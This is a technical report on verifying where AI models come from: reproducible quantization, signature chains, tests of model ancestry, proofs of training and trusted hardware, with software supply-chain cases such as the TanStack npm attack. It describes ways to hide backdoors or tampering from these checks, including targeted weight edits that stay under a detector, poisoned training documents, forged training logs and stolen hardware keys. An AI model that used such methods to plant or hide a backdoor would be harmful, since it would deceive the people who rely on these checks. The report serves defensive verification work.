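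This result shows only that records are missing. It doesn't show that anyone converted a model dishonestly or that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its own metadata. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. On 19 cards the publisher named the version of llama.cpp, the program that did the conversion, but no card listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

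A verifier could obtain the other inputs, full-precision weights and any calibration data, for 148 of the 198 repositories. This is an upper limit because it counts the declared base model's weights as sufficient, and those are the wrong weights for a fine-tune. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111.

### Re-deriving eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. All four belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most. They compared the files tensor by tensor, a tensor being one of the tables that hold a model's weights. The last two columns of this table give the results once they had supplied the missing settings:

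| File | Tensors | Match from the card alone (x86) | Match with settings (x86) | Match with settings (ARM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
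| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched completely on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five matched completely on ARM, the type in recent Apple computers. Only one file matched completely when the card was the only source of information.

One missing setting was the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. The publisher labeled the 4-bit files "Q4_K_M", the name of a preset, but stored some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at higher precision than the preset does. A verifier can copy the actual formats from the header of the finished file. The smallest model comes in 23 quantized types. None matched when Liu and Tsai used the standard preset, but all 23 matched on x86 when they used the copied formats. The other missing setting concerns arithmetic and mattered only on ARM.

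The two results that nearly matched on ARM differ only in blocks of zeros, which the two kinds of processor encode differently although the weights are the same. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 file came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and arithmetic setting, and none reproduced the file.

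The measurements used the publisher's own imatrix throughout. None of the 186 entries in an imatrix recomputed from the same sample text matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was under 0.01%, but quantizing with the recomputed imatrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to release the imatrix itself, not just the sample text.

Developers usually sign their original weights rather than a converter's 16-bit GGUF file, so a verifier also has to check the earlier conversion from one to the other. Liu and Tsai reproduced that conversion exactly for the one model they tried.

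### Why honest conversions differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic. To compute a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end. Suppose a machine keeps two digits. For 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.03, the first method rounds 1.43 to 1.4, adds 0.03 to get 1.43, and rounds that to 1.4. The second method computes 1.46 and rounds it to 1.5.

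Compilers choose between these methods, and the default differs between x86 and ARM. The choice matters in GGUF quantization because the program tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference determines which one the program keeps, and a different scale changes the stored codes.

With default settings, three of the four quantization types that Liu and Tsai tested gave different files on the two processors. When they told the compiler to round after each operation, all four types gave the same file on both. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for making reproducible GGUF files, had already traced the problem to this setting and proposed the change to llama.cpp in July 2026, but llama.cpp had not adopted it by September.

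The loss in quality appears negligible. In a test on one model and one collection of text, perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within measurement error.

### Tampering that looks like rounding

Until converters adopt such a setting, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai therefore tested whether the size of the differences could distinguish an honest conversion from an altered one. In a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights, switching to the default ARM build changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a single 4-bit code by one step typically moves its weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much.

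A detector that counts the larger changes can find randomly placed edits once they affect a large enough share of the weights. That share can be as low as 0.02% if the verifier knows which two environments to compare. It rises to about 0.2% if the verifier has to allow for any of five pairs of environments, in which case an attacker could hide roughly two million small edits in this model.

An attacker who chooses edits carefully can have a larger effect with fewer of them. Liu and Tsai changed only the numbers that represent one token, and kept every change too small for the detector to count. The altered model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of three prompts, which shows that a small statistical difference doesn't make a file safe. If converting the original without tampering always produces identical files, any such edit changes the digest.

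Checking a random part of the file is cheaper but unreliable. If someone has altered m of N blocks and the verifier re-derives k blocks at random, the chance of catching the change is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, the verifier must check about 810,000. To catch a single altered block with the same probability, they must check 95% of the file.

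### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match shows that the converter followed the stated procedure on the stated inputs. It does not protect against a malicious original that becomes harmful when faithfully quantized, like those that Egashira and colleagues built. A converter could also choose calibration data that steers the rounding in a harmful direction, and re-derivation would reproduce the result. The trial covered only llama.cpp, which quantizes on the main processor. Methods that run on graphics processors, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable output.

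Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything that went into the file, with digests of the weights and the imatrix. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results in a transparency log, where users could look them up instead of repeating the conversion themselves. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false claim. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined, including a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), requires both the imatrix and a usable description of the environment.

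### Signature chains

A quantized file is often several steps away from the model that a well-known developer signed. A signature chain records each step. Whoever transforms a model signs a statement containing the method and the digests of the inputs and output. Each statement is a provenance claim in CoSAI's terms, and the output of one is an input to the next. For models with many files, CoSAI suggests computing a single digest from the manifest so that other documents can use it to refer to the whole model.

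Here is an invented chain, with digests cut to four characters:

| Step | Signer | Inputs | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Training data | Pretraining | 51c0 |
| Fine-tune | Hospital | 51c0, medical texts 9ae2 | Training program and settings | 7d14 |
| Merge | Hobbyist | 7d14, legal fine-tune e830 | Average, 60% and 40% | 2b6f |
| Quantized file | Volunteer | 2b6f, imatrix c417 | Recipe and environment | a95d |

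A verifier with the quantized file computes its digest, a95d, finds the statement with that output, and checks that the volunteer signed it. The statement lists 2b6f as an input, so the verifier next finds the statement with 2b6f as its output, and continues until they reach the developer's signature on 51c0. They trace the legal fine-tune along a separate branch. The verifier doesn't have to download any of the parent models for this, because the statements contain only digests. However, Spoczynski and Melara warn that some models involve dozens of parties, and each adds another signature to check and another identity to judge.

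A complete chain shows that four named parties made consistent claims, but those claims may still be false. The volunteer could name 2b6f as the input and publish something else, and a stranger could name 51c0 as the parent of an unrelated model to benefit from the developer's reputation. By signing the base model, the developer doesn't endorse anything made from it.

Suppose the hobbyist never signed the merge. The volunteer's statement still leads to 2b6f, and the hospital's still leads from 51c0 to 7d14, but no statement connects the two. If the hobbyist left an unsigned note with the proportions, the verifier can download both parents and repeat the merge. An exact match would confirm the note, whoever wrote it. A missing signature matters more for a fine-tune, because the verifier usually can't repeat the training and has nobody to hold accountable for the claim.

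Suppose the hospital signed its fine-tune but later deleted it from the hub. Every signature in the chain remains valid, because verifying them requires only its digest, 7d14. But only someone who kept a copy of the fine-tune can repeat the merge or test the fine-tune for a backdoor. They can use the digest to confirm that they have the right copy. Missing inputs are common in practice. Of the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined, 50 lacked either retrievable full-precision weights or the imatrix.

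Quantization tends to be the last step in a model's derivation. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that 99.41% of quantized models on Hugging Face have no recorded descendants. A verifier can therefore often re-derive the final step, even when it has to trust the signers about the earlier ones.

### Merges

A merge has several parents, so its statement has to list all of them with their proportions. For some merge methods, the statement also has to include the random seed. DARE, for example, discards a random selection of each parent's changes before combining them, so a different seed gives a different model. Liu and Tsai did not test whether published merges can be re-derived from their parents.

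When the recipe is missing, the weights themselves can reveal the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, use the fact that most merges are close to a weighted sum of their parents:

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1,

where y is a sample of the merged model's weights, xᵢ is the same sample from parent i, and αᵢ is that parent's share. Parents of a merge usually descend from one base and are nearly identical, which makes their shares hard to separate. Subtracting the base solves this. Suppose two weights are (5.0, 3.0) in the base, (5.2, 3.0) in one parent, (5.0, 3.1) in the other, and (5.12, 3.04) in the merge. The parents changed the base by (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the merge changed it by (0.12, 0.04), so the shares are 60% and 40%.

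For a merge called Monarch-7B, whose author had published parent shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, however, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. It also requires a list of candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

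A merged model can perform worse if the information about an adapter's base model is wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined public adapters for Llama 3.1 and found that one had been trained on Llama 3. A merge that included it scored 21.7 percentage points below the original model on a mathematics test. Without it and another adapter that did almost nothing, the loss was 9.2 points. Of four adapters they considered for version 0.3 of a Mistral model, two declared an earlier version as their base. If an adapter's signed statement included the digest of its base, software could automatically refuse to merge it into a different model.

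### Fine-tunes

Training is much harder to repeat than quantization. It processes examples in a random order, and results can depend on the hardware, so Spoczynski and Melara expect exact reproduction to be difficult. Liu and Tsai got slightly different numbers when they tried to recompute an imatrix, which only required running a finished model over some text. In training, each small difference affects all the updates that follow.

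A verifier therefore usually can't check a signed statement about a fine-tune by recomputation. The statement can still name the exact base, dataset and program, which helps investigators if one of them turns out to be compromised. Some systems produce such records automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes one, AIBoMGen, which signs a list of datasets, settings and digests while the model trains.

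### How reliable is the declared base model?

Most public models come without a signed chain. Hugging Face has an optional field, base_model, in which an uploader can name the parent model, but Hugging Face doesn't verify the entry.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in 25.8%. Among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% still lacked it. Few of the repositories without this information can hold models that have no base, since Lan and colleagues class over 99% of the models on the site as fine-tuned derivatives. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports base information for a similar share, 29.6% of 1.9 million models, and found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets.

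A filled-in field may also be wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true line of descent. Model cards often name the original ancestor and skip the models in between. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimates, from 500 cards read by hand, that fewer than half of the cards with useful information about ancestry named the immediate parent. In the invented chain above, such a card would mention the developer's base model but not the hospital or the hobbyist.

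The method of conversion is often missing too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models, over half of which had no entry for whether the uploader had fine-tuned, quantized or merged the parent. Filling the gaps with a classifier that used configuration files and tags raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had seemed isolated became part of longer chains. The added links are predictions, so they are useful for mapping the hub but too weak for deciding whether to trust a particular model.

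In another survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), only 27.9% of 50 model publishers and 31.4% of 95 users said they traced a model beyond its immediate parent. About one in twenty of the invited users replied, and they may care more about such questions than most users do.

### Testing descent from the weights

If a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, or names a doubtful one, the weights may still show where the model came from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights resemble its parent's far more than those of a model trained from scratch.

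Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't affect the output. Two models that started from different random weights have no reason to line up unit by unit, whereas a fine-tune keeps its parent's order. The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them T times and measures again. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing such a close match between unrelated models, is

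p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles is as similar, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test can give far smaller p-values. Among 21 models, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even where one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

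Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches the units of the two models. It still worked after shuffling and after whole layers were retrained from scratch, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee. Neither test detects distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another model's outputs, because the two models share no weights.

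These tests establish that two models are related but not which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, find the direction with the help of a third model, W, from the same family. For a pair A and B, they compute

cos(A) = ⟨B − A, W − A⟩ / (‖B − A‖ ‖W − A‖),

which is high when B and W lie in similar directions from A. They then compute the same quantity from B and pick the model with the lower value as the parent. Take a parent at (0, 0) with children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Seen from the parent, the children lie at right angles, so the cosine is 0. Seen from the first child, the parent and the other child lie in partly the same direction, and the cosine is 0.71.

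This rule matched the declared direction in 95.3% of parent-child decisions across 176 language models. It can fail if the child barely differs from its parent and the third model has changed much more in a similar direction. The score also depends on the accuracy of the declarations, which came from Hugging Face metadata. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the declared base as correct. A wrong declaration would make a correct result count as an error, and models with no declared parent are missing from the evaluation.

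Bin Adil and Aamir avoided this problem by choosing models whose publishers had documented their parentage elsewhere. Their tool found the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. It reads only a few hundred megabytes of each model and also works on GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to its full-precision parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

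Such a result is evidence of ancestry, but it can't show that a conversion was faithful. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their tool can't reliably distinguish the two. It could therefore return the same result for a faithful 4-bit copy of the Mistral model and for a copy that someone had briefly retrained to add a backdoor.

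## Protocol tests: signed claims about training and proof of training

A hospital that fine-tunes a model can sign the claim "this model was trained on dataset D with code P". The signature proves only that the hospital made this claim. Evidence that the claim is true can come from a log of the training run, an auditor who repeats the run, a cryptographic proof, or hardware that signs a record of the programs it runs. All of these require more resources than a signature, and researchers have shown how to fake some of them.

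### What attestation formats record

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about a model's training to its files, so enforcement varies from team to team. They propose a gate that checks attestations before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment.

Such a gate needs attestations in a standard format. One candidate is the machine-learning bill of materials, which lists the components that went into a model. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, notes that two formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins but provide no cryptographic check.

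Sharif's own proposal is a draft posted at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. Individuals can post drafts there without the IETF's endorsement, and this version, dated March 31, expired on October 2. It describes a chain of attestations covering the training data, the weights, any quantized version, the server that runs the model, and each output. Every attestation after the first contains the digest of the one before it. These are the main fields that concern training:

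| Field | Example in the draft | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | A SHA-256 value | Whether it matches the weights they have |
| Digest of all training documents | A SHA-256 value | Whether it matches a set of documents, if the signer shares them |
| Licensing | Every document is licensed | Nothing without the documents and their licenses |
| Screening for poisoned data | No documents flagged | Nothing without the documents and the screening program |
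| Link from the weights to the data | Digest of the data attestation | Whether the signer named that attestation |

The last field contains the signer's claim that this data produced these weights, and only the signer's word supports it. A signer who trained on other data could enter the same digest. The format has no field for the training code, and its field for evidence from trusted hardware covers only the server that runs the finished model.

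The screening field is weak evidence even when the signer is honest. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed. That many would make up only 0.0017% of the draft's example dataset of 15 million documents, and a screening program could easily miss them.

For quantized models, the draft recommends rejecting files whose layers differ too much from the original. Liu and Tsai point out that a small, targeted edit evades this kind of check. A separate IETF draft (2026) defines standard claims about the weights and training data of AI agents, so that systems run by different organizations can exchange these claims.

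### Committing to a dataset

A developer accused of training on a pirated book might want to prove that the book was not in the training data without publishing the data. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a commitment for this purpose. The developer places a hidden form of every training item in a tree of digests, like the one in a transparency log, and publishes the top digest.

Proving that an item is in the set works the same way as proving that an entry is in a log. Proving that an item is absent also requires a fixed position for every possible item. A function with a secret key assigns these positions, and the developer can prove that a position is correct without revealing the key.

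Suppose a tiny tree has 100 positions, with committed items at 12, 37 and 80. If the book's position is 52, the developer proves that this is the correct position for the book and that it is empty. The positions look random, and the tree stores each item's digest mixed with a random number, so the proof doesn't expose the other items.

In a test with 100 million items, making the commitment took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. However, these proofs cover only exact copies. A developer who had trained on the book with one comma removed could still prove that the original is absent, because the altered text would have a different position.

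A more basic gap is that the commitment doesn't prove which data the training used. A developer could commit to a clean dataset, train on that dataset plus a pirated library, and then correctly prove that no pirated book is in the commitment. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest combining the commitment with a proof of training or a TEE.

### Training logs and the attacks on them

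Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using a log of the training run as evidence. They had two uses in mind: settling disputes over who trained a model, and checking work that a developer had outsourced. Training changes the weights in many small steps. In its basic form, each step computes

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(Wᵢ₋₁),

where L is the model's error on a small batch of examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which examples each step used. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

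The verifier's recomputed result rarely matches the logged one exactly, because graphics processors introduce small rounding differences. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a distance δ of the logged one. To save computation, the verifier can check only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log will contain large jumps.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log for a stolen model would take at least as much work as training it. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that took less work, made by altering the training examples so that each step has almost no effect. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one of these attacks to work. Another worked only if the attacker could choose the number of steps between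 checkpoints, which the verifier normally sets. But they also found simpler attacks without this limitation.

In one of them, a thief picks random starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and saves points along the line as checkpoints. The thief logs a learning rate close to zero. Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.008 and one weight moves from 0 to 1 in 1,000 equal steps. Two neighboring checkpoints could be 0.500 and 0.501. When the verifier repeats the training from 0.500 with the tiny learning rate, the weight stays at almost exactly 0.500. The difference of 0.001 is within the tolerance, so the log passes even though the thief did no training.

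Fang and colleagues tested this attack on two image classifiers, and it worked even when the verifier checked every update. A smaller δ might expose the attack but could also make the verifier reject honest logs. In another attack, the thief knew that the verifier would check the five largest updates in each pass. The thief made five large, real updates and faked the rest, so the verifier never checked the fakes. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

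### Checking a developer's account of the data

Unlike a thief, a dishonest signer ran the real training and has the true log, but wants to report a false one that omits some of the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines this as a separate problem, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops tests for it. In these tests, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, code and checkpoints.

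Their first safeguard ties the training run to one dataset. The developer computes a seed

s = H(H(d₁), …, H(dₙ), r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. A public program turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in the data gives an unrelated order, so a false dataset would not fit the order visible in the checkpoints.

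This rule would also stop a signer from planting the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which depends on specially chosen random numbers. The developer can try only about 4 billion values of r, far too few to find one that produces such numbers by luck.

Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a text d and weights W, they calculate

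M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss is lower when the model predicts a text better. M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then gradually declines. Checkpoints invented by drawing a straight line don't show these jumps, so this test detects the kind of forgery that defeated proof-of-learning.

Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Repeating suspicious parts of the run requires more computation. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and the memory effect also appeared in published models with up to a billion weights.

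The memory test can't find undisclosed data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one section of the GPT-2 run. The weights changed more than usual in that section, and repeating the training for that section confirmed that something was wrong.

That addition came to about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model contained about 400,000. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't catch small additions of this kind, or small direct edits to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training, so the developer can't fix the data in advance.

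### Auditors who repeat the training

Repeating the whole training run would catch a small addition if the results were exactly reproducible. But to do this for every model, a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor therefore repeats the training only when a client suspects a problem.

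The auditor stores the weights in a tree of digests as training proceeds. If the auditor's final result differs from the trainer's, they compare digests from the middle of the run to see which half contains the first disagreement, then repeat this on that half until they find the disputed step. For a run of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons.

One difference in rounding would change every later digest and make an honest trainer look guilty. The trainer therefore gives the auditor extra information that removes the effects of different hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes this approach as rounding intermediate results before errors can build up. Its own subject is reproducing a graphics processor's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It notes that even one graphics processor can give different results if it schedules the same calculation's operations differently.

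*PoTS* (2025) checks for backdoors during training and tolerates small differences in the weights. An auditor repeats the trainer's steps on the same batches of data and measures the distance between the two sets of weights. Several honest runs with different random variation show how large this distance normally gets, and a distance above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The method is designed to catch a trainer who departs from the agreed recipe. If the agreed data contains poisoned examples, the auditor's model learns the backdoor too, and the distance stays small.

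### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. For training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the finished weights, along with a proof that the stated program produces those weights from that dataset. To create the proof, the developer expresses the training as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime. The verifier checks the equations at randomly chosen points, where a false record of the training almost certainly fails.

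Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built Kaizen, a system for neural networks. After each training step, Kaizen produces a proof that covers that step and all the earlier ones. The proof stays at 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, no matter how long the training lasts.

Creating the proofs takes much longer. For an image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images, each step took 22 minutes, so one pass through 50,000 images would take about 48 days. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) gives a lower figure for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step, which would reduce the total to about 33 days. The paper describes proving every step of a large language model's training as impractical with current methods.

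Later systems reduce the cost by proving less:

| System | What the proof covers | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step in training an image classifier with 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of a small adapter on a public language model | 17–31 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | One evaluation of a finished language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts measured |

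*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a fine-tuned model came from a stated public model, training program and committed dataset. Proving a 10,000-step run would take roughly two to four days, and the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves the calculations in adapter training while keeping the weights and data secret. Neither system's proof covers how the base model was trained.

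In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Despite the name, this doesn't prove anything about the training process, so in CoSAI's terms it supports a property claim but not a provenance claim.

The order of these steps matters because a developer who sees the test texts first can train the model to do well on them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier protocols for proving properties of private models. Most either didn't specify when the developer sees the test data or assumed that the developer's data or model was trustworthy. Even the protocols that avoided this problem proved a result only for the test data, so the model could behave differently on other inputs.

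A verifier also has to connect the proof to the signed files. *zkLLMPoT* uses a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to whole numbers, which makes the equations simpler. The proof applies to that copy's score, and the copy may behave differently from the original. The commitment in the proof also differs from the digests in an OMS manifest, so the verifier needs evidence that both refer to the same model.

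### Training inside trusted hardware

With a TEE, training does not have to be turned into equations, because the hardware uses a protected key to sign a statement of which program ran. If the program also records the digests of the data it read and the weights it produced, the statement links the code, the data and the model. The verifier then relies on the hardware and its manufacturer to confirm the trainer's claims.

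*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype of such a system, built at Intel Labs. The prototype monitors a model's development from training to deployment and records which inputs and steps produced each result. Trusted hardware and a transparency log protect these records from later changes.

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can steal the keys that make these statements trustworthy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes two such attacks. The first, WireTap, which became public on September 30, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract a signing key from an older type of Intel TEE in under 45 minutes. With this key, the researchers forged statements that Intel's verification software accepted.

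The second attack, TEE.fail, followed on October 28 and cost about the same. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between the processor and its memory to read the data passing through. SecurityWeek reported that this exposed keys from current Intel and AMD systems. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads, which depends on the Intel or AMD hardware to establish trust. An attacker could therefore run an AI program unprotected while a verifier received a statement that the protection was on.

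These attacks require physical access, which is much easier for a dishonest developer, who may own the machines that trained the model, than for an outsider who wants to spy on a cloud customer. With a stolen key, the developer could sign a statement that program P trained on dataset D when that run never took place.

The WireTap paper recommends that networks require further permission instead of accepting TEEs from anyone. For proof of training, a verifier could similarly require that an independent data center house the machines. The evidence would then depend on the data center's honesty and physical security as well as on the hardware.

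### Accurate records of harmful training

Suppose one of these methods eventually proves beyond doubt that program P trained a model on dataset D. If D contains 250 poisoned documents, the model may have a backdoor even though the proof is correct, just as malicious software can come with an accurate record of how it was built.

The verifier would at least know which data to inspect, but inspection can miss a secret behavior. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way for the owner of a dataset to detect language models trained on it. The owner adds specially written texts that teach the model a secret behavior without including any example of it in the training data. An attacker could use the same technique, and a verifier who searched all of dataset D for examples of the behavior would find none.

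## Case reports: malicious releases with valid signatures

There is no known public report of a signed model that later turned out to contain a backdoor. Ordinary software has a longer record, which includes many malicious releases with valid signatures and provenance attestations.

The lack of known cases involving signed models is weak evidence that signed models are safe. Model signing is new and most published models are still unsigned, so attackers have had little reason to steal a signer's identity. Some signed models may also have backdoors that nobody has noticed.

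The software cases are the closest evidence for models because the signing systems overlap. Many software packages get their attestations through Sigstore, which model signers also use. In both fields, an automated workflow can sign without a person present. Kliukovkin argues that the kinds of attack already demonstrated on software components transfer directly to models.

### How software packages get their attestations

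Programmers share code through registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that these registries accept uploads from anyone with an account. A registry can sign each package, which protects users from altered copies on other servers. But if a thief uploads a package with a stolen access token, the registry signs it just as it would a genuine release.

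Trusted publishing replaces these long-lived tokens. Many projects keep their code on GitHub and use its GitHub Actions service to test, build and publish each release automatically, following instructions called a workflow. With trusted publishing, GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived login token, which the registry accepts as permission to publish. The workflow can also use its identity to get a Sigstore certificate and sign an attestation stating which repository and workflow produced the package. Nobody has to store a secret that a thief could copy months later, but anyone who takes control of the workflow can publish in the project's name.

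### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, which summarizes the project's own account. Each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart (Tenable, *CVE-2026-45321*, 2026).

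The attack had three steps:

1. The day before, an attacker made a copy of a TanStack repository and proposed a seemingly harmless change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran code from outside proposals with the project's own permissions, so the attacker's code ran inside the trusted repository.
2. This code put altered files in a cache, a store of components that workflows reuse to save time. The workflow that published TanStack's releases used the same cache.
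3. When the maintainers later accepted some unrelated changes, the release workflow started and loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then copied the workflow's login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations that gave the correct repository, workflow and branch, so nothing in the attestations distinguished them from ordinary releases. The attackers did not steal an npm token or forge a signature.

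The malware ran as soon as a developer installed an affected package. It collected the developer's credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the developer maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Packages on npm contain program code, so their infection doesn't mean anyone altered Mistral's models.

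The malware also reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware took some credentials from code repositories these employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS and other systems, so the attack on TanStack put a second signer's identity at risk. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with these certificates, but it replaced them as a precaution, and Mac users had to update their apps by June 12.

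Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, which TanStack admitted was partly luck. The malware had accidentally broken the project's tests, and might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. In the SolarWinds attack on network management software, which became public in 2020, backdoored files went undetected for months. HiddenLayer attributes this partly to the files' valid digital certificate.

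The TanStack attack was part of a larger campaign. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket dates the start of the campaign to April 29 and suspects a group called TeamPCP.

### What the SLSA build levels require

Several reports said that the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a specification that grades how reliable a build system's provenance attestations are. The SLSA project published a correction. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

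| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the build system must do | Run builds on a hosted service that signs the provenance | Also isolate builds from each other and keep signing credentials out of their reach |
| Attack it stops | An outsider publishes an impostor package and claims that it came from the real repository | Code in one build alters another build or steals its signing identity |
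| Whom the user has to trust | Every developer who can influence the build | The operator of the build service |

Level 2 helps against impostor packages. Suppose a company uses an internal package called "billing-tools" and a stranger uploads a malicious package with that name to a public registry. The stranger can't produce a valid attestation that points to the company's repository, so a user who requires one will reject the malicious package.

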